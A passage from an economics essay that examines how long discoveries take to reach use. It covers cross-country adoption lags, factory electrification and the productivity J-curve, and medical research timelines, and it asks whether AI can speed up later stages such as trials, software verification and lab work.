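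These averages are poor guides to how long a discovery takes to reach its first users. They give Nigeria as much weight as the US if both have the same number of usable estimates, and nearly three quarters of Fink and colleagues' estimates come from developing economies. Their trend lines imply the following typical lags:

| Year of invention | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
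| 1820 | 39 years | 94 years |
| 1885 | 25 years | 42 years |
| 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |

The 45-year lag does not predict when a new material will reach its first factory. The lag also ends when a country starts using a technology, so it excludes the time the technology then takes to spread among the country's firms and households.

### Arriving sooner but used less

Poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich countries do, but they use them much less. Comin and Mestieri measure the delay and the intensity of use separately by comparing different countries' growth curves for the same technology. A later start shifts a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use lowers it, even in the long run and after allowing for the country's income.

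One study finds that the gap in adoption lags between Western and other countries has narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in intensity of use has widened. The average country in its sample uses a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries do, and intensity outside the West relative to the West falls by about 0.5% for each year later a technology was invented. Low use matters more for realised gains than a delay does, because a country that never uses a technology much never gets most of the benefit.

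Comin and Mestieri calculate that these differences could account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. The calculation depends on their model, and bad government or poor schooling could hold down both incomes and the use of technology. They do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year. This result can be reconciled with Comin and Mestieri's because it follows one technology as it ages, whereas theirs compares older technologies with newer ones. Countries can grow more alike in their use of telephones, and later in their use of computers, even if the gap that eventually remains is wider for computers. Comin and colleagues also found that the logistic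 curve stops fitting when the measure includes how intensively a technology is used, since a country where every firm owns a computer can still buy many more.

Fink and colleagues report that the gap in intensity has begun to close for the newest technologies. Some of their estimates are below, converted to percentages of the intensity in advanced economies.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Intensity in the average country |
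|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 74% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The evidence for the reversal is weak. It comes from three generations of mobile networks, where the data measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A government can cover nearly everyone with a few thousand masts while many people can't afford to go online. The figure for the internet, which measures how many people use it, shows no reversal.

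### Jobs across the United States

Job advertisements suggest that technologies also spread slowly within a rich country. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) identified 1,286 technologies by looking for new phrases, such as "cloud computing", that appeared in several US patents and had a Wikipedia page about a technology. They then traced, across 917 urban areas, 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned any of these technologies.

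In the decade after a technology takes off, the geographic concentration of its jobs falls by 18.5%. Kalyani and colleagues say this implies that the jobs take more than 50 years to disperse fully. That figure assumes that concentration falls by 18.5% of its original level every decade. If it instead fell by 18.5% of what remained each decade, about 36% of the original concentration would be left after 50 years.

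Either way, 50 years overestimates how long people wait for the benefits. Jobs that involve using a technology spread faster than jobs in researching, developing and producing it, which tend to stay where it began. A bank in Ohio can use cloud computing without hiring anyone to design it. Kalyani and colleagues also point out that employers stop mentioning a technology once it becomes ordinary, so job advertisements can miss the technologies that have spread most widely. They restrict the study to fairly recent technologies to reduce this problem.

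The skills employers ask for change slowly too. When a technology emerges, 57.1% of the jobs that mention it require a college degree, and 30 years later 50.2% still do. Some of the decline seems to come from standardisation, which makes the technology easier for less educated workers to use. More training and experience do not seem to be major causes. A product that anyone can use may therefore spread faster than one that depends on teaching people a difficult skill.

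### The technologies missing from the data

All these samples include only technologies that succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate what share of discoveries is never used. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in their source because they had good data from both rich and poor countries, and assumed they represented everything invented in the period. Kalyani and colleagues included only technologies influential enough to appear in several patents.

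Discoveries that never reach use have no lag to measure, so leaving them out makes the average lag too short as a guide to discoveries in general. But the samples also leave out thousands of small improvements that may have spread quickly. A better drill bit fits an existing drill, whereas a railway needs land, track and stations. The typical useful discovery could therefore spread faster or slower than these technologies did.

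### When it pays to wait

Adopting a technology late can be reasonable. Hall and Khan (2003) explain that when a buyer is unsure of the benefits and can't recover the cost, waiting to learn more has value. Waiting can also make sense when the buyer is certain the technology works but expects a better version soon.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and earns $15,000 a year indefinitely, starting a year after the purchase. At a discount rate of 10%, those earnings are worth $150,000, so buying it now gives a profit of $50,000. If next year's model costs the same but earns $20,000 a year, waiting gives a profit worth about $91,000 today.

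Now suppose the machine keeps improving and the firm can afford only one. If each year's model earns $1,000 more than the last, the firm should buy in five or six years. If each earns $5,000 more, it should wait nine or ten. Faster progress lengthens the wait but raises the present value of the firm's profit from about $62,000 to $212,000. Abundant discoveries could therefore slow adoption without reducing gains. But if every customer waits, the manufacturer has no sales to pay for the next model.

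Waiting for a better version of a technology makes less sense when it is easy to switch later. Sutch describes a field test of 41 popular corn hybrids introduced between 1934 and 1989, in which average yield rose by 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of introduction. A farmer in the 1930s still had little reason to wait for better hybrids, because he could buy new seed each year. He had more reason to wait before buying the tractor and fertiliser tank used with the seed, since they were harder to replace.

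### Faster spread for newer technologies

Newer technologies reach countries sooner. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. They acknowledge that this linear trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the lag would eventually fall below zero. Still, an average lag that includes older technologies such as steamships is too high for most things invented now.

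Part of the recent speed-up comes from the choice of start dates. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after years of development, but they date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 prototype. A lag that starts at a commercial launch leaves out most of translation, so the 2-year lag for 4G isn't comparable to the 56-year lag for solar power.

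Another problem is that the 4G figures stop in 2023, so the average delay leaves out countries that start later and comes out too short. Both problems are much smaller for personal computers and the internet, which still spread far faster than railways did. It is less certain that a new drug or alloy would spread as fast. Solar power is also recent, but it had to become much cheaper before most countries had reason to install it.

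### Do many technologies slow one another?

None of these lags shows that technologies spread more slowly when more of them arrive together, which is the capacity limit on diffusion that premise 3 requires.

Suppose ten equally demanding technologies appear at once, and each would have a *k* of 0.3 on its own. If they don't interfere with each other, all ten spread from 10% to 90% of users in about 15 years. If they have to share a fixed amount of workers' time and managers' attention, *k* might fall to 0.03 for each, and the same spread would take 146 years. No more technologies would finish spreading per year than if they had come one at a time.

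New technologies could plausibly slow one another's spread. More than half of the early jobs in Kalyani and colleagues' data require a degree, so a large number of new technologies would compete for the same graduates. Firms also have limited money for new equipment. But technologies can help one another, since a firm that has learned to use one may find the next easier to learn, or may need both to get the full benefit.

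Most of the direct evidence concerns closely related factory technologies. *The Diffusion of Complementary Technologies* examines computer-aided design and computer-controlled machine tools. Firms that had adopted either one became much more likely to adopt the other, and firms were more likely to adopt both together than just one. This makes sense because a machine tool can work directly from a design made on a computer.

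Stoneman and Toivanen (1997), in *The Diffusion of Multiple Technologies*, studied five technologies spreading through British manufacturing at the same time, including computers and coated cutting tools. They found some evidence that firms copy one another, though less than earlier studies had, and mixed evidence that the benefit of a technology falls as more firms adopt it. Such a fall would come from competition among users of the same technology, so it would not show that different technologies hinder one another.

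These results count against the idea that every new technology reduces the capacity to adopt others, but they provide little evidence about unrelated technologies. A hospital that installs a new scanner may have less time to introduce a new kind of surgery, even if a factory does better by buying two machines that work together. Direct evidence on cases like the hospital's is hard to find.

Adoption lags have shortened for two centuries, even as inventions accumulated. This gives optimists some support, because lags would be expected to lengthen if technologies strongly crowded one another out. But countries also became richer and better educated during that time, so their capacity to adopt technologies may have grown fast enough to prevent delays, and it might not keep up with a sudden tenfold rise in inventions. The samples also include only technologies that succeeded, so they would miss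 any that others crowded out completely.

Kalyani and colleagues' public dataset would allow a better test. It gives the year in which each of 1,286 technologies took off, so a researcher could check whether those that emerged in the same year as many others spread more slowly across the 917 areas. The comparison would have to separate technologies that compete for the same workers from those that work well together, because the two effects could cancel out in an average even if both were large.

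## Changing the way work is done

A technology can reach nearly every firm in an industry and still do little for output, because firms tend to put it into workplaces designed for the technology it replaces. Although a manufacturer could buy an electric motor in a day, American industry took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electric power, because the biggest gains came only after manufacturers rebuilt their factories around it.

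### From one steam engine to many motors

By 1990, American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factory electrification had been through a similar phase.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. According to an article on the history site HNN, manufacturers therefore arranged their factories on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines of one type usually stood together, so workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth between departments. Changing one department could require stopping the whole plant.

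New York and London had electricity generating stations by 1881. But around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to David's figures, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that steam still supplied about 80%.

Manufacturers moved from steam to electricity in three steps:

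1. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts.
2. In "group drive", they used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Often they simply added these motors to the equipment they already had.
3. In "unit drive", they gave each machine its own motor.

Unit drive eliminated the shafts and belts. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead machinery, so manufacturers could build lighter, single-story factories. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster, and they could alter one section without stopping the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) points out that these advantages went well beyond the saving in fuel.

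Group drive remained popular until the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17.

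### What manufacturers were waiting for

Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms only during the First World War. David and Wright attribute much of the rest to old factories that still worked. A plant built for steam or water power could run for decades, and its owner would have lost money by replacing it early. During the investment boom of the 1920s, many firms built new plants and designed them for unit drive.

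Waiting for old buildings to wear out can long delay the use of discoveries, but it doesn't necessarily limit how many are eventually used. Suppose a firm rebuilds its factory every 30 years and new technologies appear at random times. Each technology waits 15 years on average for the next rebuild, whether one appears or fifty do. The firm can put all fifty into the new building if they fit together and the designers understand them, although both conditions get harder to meet as the number grows.

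In the 1920s, automated materials handling, continuous chemical processes and Henry Ford's assembly-line layout spread alongside unit drive. Electric power suited all of them, and a manufacturer building a new plant could adopt several at once.

### Doubts about the comparison with computers

Electricity probably does not explain all of the productivity gains of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute some of them to changes in the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. Some of the gains might therefore have come without unit drive.

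Other countries offer a partial check. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, compare the growth of output per worker in four countries' factories:

| Country | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3% (1889–1906) | 2.2% (1906–29) |
| Britain | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 2.5% (1929–37) |
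| Japan | 0.9% (1896–1927) | 3.1% (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.1% (1885–1913) | 2.8% (1925–38) |

In the first three countries, growth sped up as electricity spread. In Germany, however, growth after 1925 was no faster than in earlier good periods and did not make up the ground lost since 1913. Much of the American speed-up also came before unit drive was widespread, since most of it falls between 1906 and 1924 once Ristuccia and Solomou allow for the business cycle. They measure output per worker instead of total factor productivity, which may partly explain why their dates differ from David and Wright's.

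Triplett (1998) objects to comparing computers with electric power because their prices fell so differently. Computing became more than 2,000 times cheaper in about 45 years, whereas electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. Firms quickly replaced mechanical calculators with computers, but many kept their waterwheels after electric power became available. They also computerised their most valuable tasks first, so each fall in price led them to add uses that were worth less. If this is right, computers had no large delayed benefit to wait for.

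That argument is stronger for computers than for the changes firms have to make around them, because cheaper computing does not make it cheaper to merge two departments or retrain a sales force. David later defended the comparison with new evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. American productivity growth also rose sharply in the mid-1990s, a little over forty years after the first commercial computers, which fits David's forecast better than Triplett's doubts. But that boom lasted only about a decade, while the one that began in the 1920s helped start a period of high growth that continued into the 1970s.

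### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the years of reorganisation look worse than they are, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of the economy's output. A firm also invests when its staff spend a year redesigning how they work, but statisticians usually count the staff's wages as an ordinary cost.

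Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's methods. In the third year, those ten return to making goods, and the new methods let each of the 100 employees produce goods worth $115,000.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10.0m | $9.0m | $9.0m | $11.5m |
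| Redesign work, valued at cost | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m | 0 |
| Measured output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per employee including redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 28% in the third. If the redesign counts as output, productivity never falls, and it later rises by 15%.

Measured total factor productivity also ends up too high. The firm has invested $2 million in its new methods, and if it needs 15% of that each year to cover wear and a normal return, $300,000 of its extra output goes to paying for the investment. The true gain in efficiency is therefore 12%, but statisticians who do not know about the investment will record 15%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs too high, roughly in the shape of a J.

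In a whole economy, firms reorganise at different times, so the dip is shallower and longer. If firms always spent the same amount on reorganising, the two errors could cancel out. The J-curve appears when this spending rises quickly, as it might after a technology that many firms can use arrives.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that American total factor productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure when hidden investment connected with computers and software is counted. They infer this investment partly from share prices, since investors often value a firm at more than its measurable assets cost. This lets them estimate investment that no one records, but a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or too much optimism.

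Spending on reorganisation can also fail. Triplett cites a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion. If the redesign in the example had failed, the fall in productivity would have been a real loss, and counting $2 million of new capital would have been a mistake.

### American factories that adopted AI early

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve inside firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with records for tens of thousands of businesses. The AI they studied was mostly older technology than chatbots, such as systems that check product photos for defects.

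McElheran and colleagues found that factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Using a second method, meant to account for firms choosing whether to use AI, they estimated a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to firms on the margin of adopting AI, and they do not think it describes firms that were well prepared.

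The way statisticians measure productivity does not fully explain these losses. Factories that adopted AI also earned lower profits, held more half-finished goods in stock, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older factories did worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from dropping management practices that had been working well.

Early adopters that survived tended to grow faster later. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. That comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it overstates the growth a firm could expect when it started using AI. The performance data also end in 2022, too early to show whether the later gains made up for the losses.

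A real loss limits embedding more than a statistical one does. The firm in the example only has to wait, but a small manufacturer whose profits fall may run out of cash before the new methods start to pay. It also has good reason not to reorganise around a second new technology until it has recovered from the first.

### Soccer balls in Pakistan

Even a cheap improvement that requires almost no reorganisation can fail if it leaves the people who have to use it worse off. The best evidence comes from Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose firms make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017) invented a better way to cut the material and gave it to some of the firms.

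A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut by pressing a metal die into sheets of artificial leather. The new die fit more pentagons on each sheet by arranging them in the densest known packing. By a conservative estimate, it cut total costs by about 1%. With average profit margins of 8%, that would raise a firm's profit by more than a tenth.

Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms in May 2012 and expected them to adopt it quickly. By August 2013 only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked the others why they hadn't, the most common answer was resistance from employees.

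More than 90% of the firms paid cutters a fixed sum per piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would have earned less and the owner would have kept the savings. Some told the owner the die was no good. One large firm outside the group of 35 bought 40 of the dies, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

In September 2013 the researchers divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. Firms in one group got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In the other group, the researchers also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each if they could show the owner they had mastered the die. Each group had 13 firms that were not already using the die. Within six months, five of the 13 whose workers were offered money had adopted it, and none of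 the 13 in the other group had.

If the offer had made no difference, there would have been about a 2% chance that all five adopters would be in the group that received it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money, the explanation, and the owner seeing a worker use the die properly. But the two bonuses came to $270 and the median firm stood to save about $413 a month, so an owner who had thought of paying them could have recovered the money in three weeks.

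Problems like this could waste many small discoveries. Twenty separate improvements that each cut costs by 1% would together save 18%, but a firm might have to settle the same dispute twenty times. If it instead changed its pay system once, it could meet less resistance to all of them. Such a firm can therefore absorb more discoveries if its managers fix the cause of the resistance than if they handle each dispute separately.

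### Seventeen years from research to practice

People who write about medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. One source is a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who added up average times for a series of steps. A study took about a year and a half to go from submission to publication and indexing, then about six years to reach reviews and textbooks. About nine more years passed before doctors used a typical procedure in half the cases where they should.

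Other researchers also arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take* (2015) points out that they measured different, overlapping parts of the process. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) traces the figure's popularity to a group of studies, including one on British heart research, that measured the time from the start of research to some form of clinical use.

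The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it seems, because they count 17 years from different starting points, either the first research or the published trial. Both could be true of the same treatment only if the research and the trial took no time, so the studies must have covered different treatments or used different definitions of practice.

Morris and colleagues conclude from their review that estimates like these are of little use to research funders. A funder can't tell from an average of 17 years whether to spend more on trials, on writing guidelines or on training doctors. Morris and colleagues want researchers to agree on the stages and definitions before collecting the data.

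The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development depended heavily on earlier research. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but research on messenger RNA vaccines, the type used in two of the earliest, had begun about thirty years before.

The 17-year figure also mixes the time doctors need to hear about a treatment with the time a hospital needs to change how it works. A test that changes who does which job requires much more change than a new pill that replaces an old one, which requires little more than a different prescription.

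### AI in breast screening

AI-supported mammography is a test of that kind, now backed by strong evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, AI scored the images so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read those with the highest risk.

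Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that women discovered between screenings were 12% less common, but chance could explain that difference. A higher detection rate can come from finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so a clear fall in cancers discovered between screenings would be better evidence that AI finds the dangerous ones.

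Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings. A programme that screens 100,000 women and reads each mammogram twice does 200,000 readings, so AI would save 88,000. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 1,760 hours of radiologists' time, or roughly one full-time job. Patients gain only if radiologists spend those hours on something useful, such as examining women whose scans look suspicious.

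Figures on how many screening programmes have changed their practice since January are hard to find. Less than a year is a short time for a public programme to make this change. It has to buy the software, connect it to its image archive, check that the AI works with its machines and patients, change any rule that requires two human readers, and decide who is responsible for a missed cancer. Much of this work is the same for every programme, so the first to finish can share its contracts and protocols.

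Programmes have another reason to hesitate. The trial began in 2021, and its researchers had to wait about two years after each screening to count the cancers that appeared before the next one. Better software has come out in the meantime, so programmes have to choose between the version tested in the trial and a newer one that lacks such evidence. Running a new trial for every update would not solve this, because newer software would come out before each trial ended.

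### How fast people have taken up AI

Firms have to build AI itself into their work, and they have started using it unusually quickly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 40% of US employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The internet took about five years to reach a level of use that AI reached in two, according to the same report. AI runs on computers that people already own, and anyone who can type can try it.

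OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown quickly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Experienced forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Some firms have gone beyond giving their staff a chatbot and built Anthropic's models into their own software. Appel and colleagues found that these firms handed the AI a whole task in 77% of cases, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary chat application. The firms are early adopters with programmers on hand, so this is weak evidence about a typical firm. Even they had trouble with complicated work, because the AI needed information that was scattered around the company. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to reorganise their data first, at considerable cost.

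### Why the measured gains are small

The productivity statistics show no comparable jump. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock-market boom. Those figures reflect spending on AI, much of which went on imports. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its customers get anything useful from it.

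AI's small share of work hours explains part of the gap between use and measured gains. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI typically raises productivity by 15 to 30% in field experiments. The August 2024 survey mentioned earlier put AI's share of American work hours at between 0.5 and 3.5%. If AI made those hours 15 to 30% more productive, the whole economy would have gained between 0.1 and 1% over nearly two years, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

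People now use AI for a larger share of their work hours, but its effect on growth depends on how much that share rises each year. If AI makes an hour's work 25% more productive, people would have to start using it for another 4% of all work hours every year to add one percentage point to annual growth. An economy in which everyone used AI for a constant tenth of their work hours would be richer than one without it, but would grow no faster.

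The gains also shrink as studies get closer to ordinary work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in field experiments, and generally less when researchers observe firms without intervening. More than 70% of the experiments involved simple, well-defined tasks. Traditional companies often changed little about how they were organised, even when employees worked faster, but programmers on open-source projects spent more time on code and less on managing the work.

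This pattern fits David's account of electricity. A firm whose employees draft reports faster with a chatbot, but still wait a week for the same three people to approve them, is like a manufacturer that adds an electric motor to its old shafts. On this reading, large gains will come when firms redesign the approval process, and the statistics will look poor until then.

Triplett's paper gives several less hopeful explanations, which economists first offered for computers. Some of the benefit may be more pleasant work, which no statistic counts. Firms may use the technology to take customers from one another, which helps individual firms but not the economy as a whole. Statisticians may also miss real gains in services such as finance, whose output they measure badly. More than 70% of private computer investment in the US went to such industries, although Triplett doubted that mismeasurement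 could explain the whole puzzle.

Triplett also warns against judging progress by the number of new things. If an economy starts with 100 products and its range grows by 10% a year, it needs 10 new products in the first year but about 26 a decade later to keep growing at the same rate. American grocery stores roughly quadrupled their range between 1948 and 1972, then only doubled it between 1972 and 1994, although shoppers in 1994 saw more new products than ever. Impressive examples of AI at work could likewise become more common every year without productivity growing any faster.

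Small gains so far are therefore weak evidence about how large the gains will eventually be. They are not evidence for the J-curve either, because a technology that never paid off would also start with a dip. If the J-curve is right, the firms that spend the most staff time redesigning their work should fall behind at first and then pull ahead. McElheran and colleagues found a similar pattern with older forms of AI. Statistical agencies could test for it with newer forms by asking firms each year how many hours their employees spend on reorganising, and tracking all of those firms, including any that close.

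## Whether AI can speed up the later stages too

Running a trial, approving a drug and reorganising a firm all involve a lot of reading, writing and planning, which AI does well. If AI increased the capacity for translation as much as it increases the capacity for discovery, premise 1 would be false and the extra discoveries would get through these later stages. Whether AI can do this depends on the kind of work each stage requires.

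| Kind of task | Examples | What limits it once AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | Trial design, filings, sales, training | Checking the results |
| Physical work | Mixing chemicals, examining patients, fitting out a factory | Robots, equipment and hands |
| Waiting on nature | The course of a disease, a crop season, the ageing of a battery | Time |
| Permission and trust | A regulator's approval, a patient's consent, a buyer's confidence | People's willingness to say yes |

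A clinical trial involves all four, so AI can transform part of it and still leave the whole nearly as slow as before.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software testing is the clearest case in which AI has expanded a later stage. Programmers often look for crashes by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Fuzzing can miss a crash that happens only on an input nobody tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem to replace such tests with proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

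Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements that the compiled program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB. It then wrote proofs of those statements, which a small program checked. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

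Experts once needed 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does everything its specification requires. That is much harder than proving that a program won't crash, but the difference in speed is still enormous.

Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Few other later stages have a check that is as reliable and easy to run.

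The proofs assume a simplified model of the computer and do not rule out other kinds of bug. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies to the changed version, so users benefit only after the maintainers accept the change. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification, which means stating exactly what a program should do. Their company sells that kind of work, but the point is sound. "Never crash" is easy to state, and the fuzz tests already checked for crashes. The rules for who qualifies for a pension are much harder to write down, and a programmer would have to get them from the people who run the scheme.

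### Paperwork, recruitment and advice in medicine

The best evidence on trial recruitment comes from a randomised comparison at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that researchers randomly split 4,476 patients into two groups. Staff read one group's medical records to see who qualified for a heart-failure trial. An AI tool read the other group's records, and staff briefly reviewed the patients it selected. Over the same period, 458 patients in the AI group were found eligible and 35 joined the trial, compared with 284 and 19 in the other group. Chance alone would produce an enrolment gap that large about 4% of the time.

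The lead author concludes that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to recruit. That may be right for one trial with a large stock of unread records. But people still had to phone eligible patients, and fewer than one in ten of those patients enrolled in either group. If all trials of heart-failure drugs used the same tool, they would also compete for the same patients. Three of the researchers own shares in a related AI company.

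AI can save much of the labour elsewhere in a trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the same screening tool cost about $0.11 per patient, compared with an estimated $34.75 for ordinary screening. In another heart-failure trial, researchers used AI to judge which of 1,597 possible events counted as outcomes and sent the uncertain cases to experts. This cut the manual work by 84% and barely changed the estimated effect of the drug. In a simulation, choosing patients who were more likely to benefit reduced the number needed by 14 to 18%. If that worked in practice, the same number of patients could fill about 16 to 22% more trials, which is useful but far short of a tenfold increase.

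Many of the larger claims have little evidence behind them. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) traced the claim that machine learning speeds up trials by 30 to 50% to a review that cites no original evidence for it. Saram picks as the best randomised evidence a study of 355 cancer patients in which AI raised screening accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%, though this overlooks the heart-failure comparison. *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that only 5.6% concerned the conduct of a trial.

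AI can also write the reports. Anthropic said in 2025 that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for a clinical study report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if a cancer drug needed three such reports in sequence, saving thirty weeks would shorten its 10.8 years of trials by only about 5%.

Training is more promising. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and workers who received them did as well with two months' experience as unaided workers with more than six. However, the model had learned from conversations with experienced workers, and nobody has experience with a new discovery yet.

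Good advice may also make little difference to outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians in Kenya in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the estimate was compatible with no effect. Because so few treatments failed in either group, AI had little room to improve on the clinicians.

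### Physical work

AI can now direct robots through long series of experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds of experiments, it reduced the protein's production cost by 40%. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures.

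That experiment suited robots because every test used the same equipment and a tiny amount of liquid. Making new crystals is less uniform, as the A-Lab's trouble identifying its products showed. Laboratory robots also cannot examine patients or install production lines.

AI keeps making it cheaper to produce designs that need physical tests. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, an AI model made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times as fast. Anyone can use the improved code. Anthropic is also co-sponsoring a design competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 proteins. That adds some testing capacity, but somebody has to pay for each further batch of tests, while the faster software can produce more designs at little cost.

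### Waiting on nature

A good prediction can sometimes make it unnecessary to wait years for a result. Dairy breeders used to wait years to judge a bull by its daughters' milk. From about 2009, American breeders could instead predict a young bull's merit from its DNA. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the typical age of the bulls that fathered the next generation of breeding bulls had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half. Milk yields then improved 50 to 100% faster per year.

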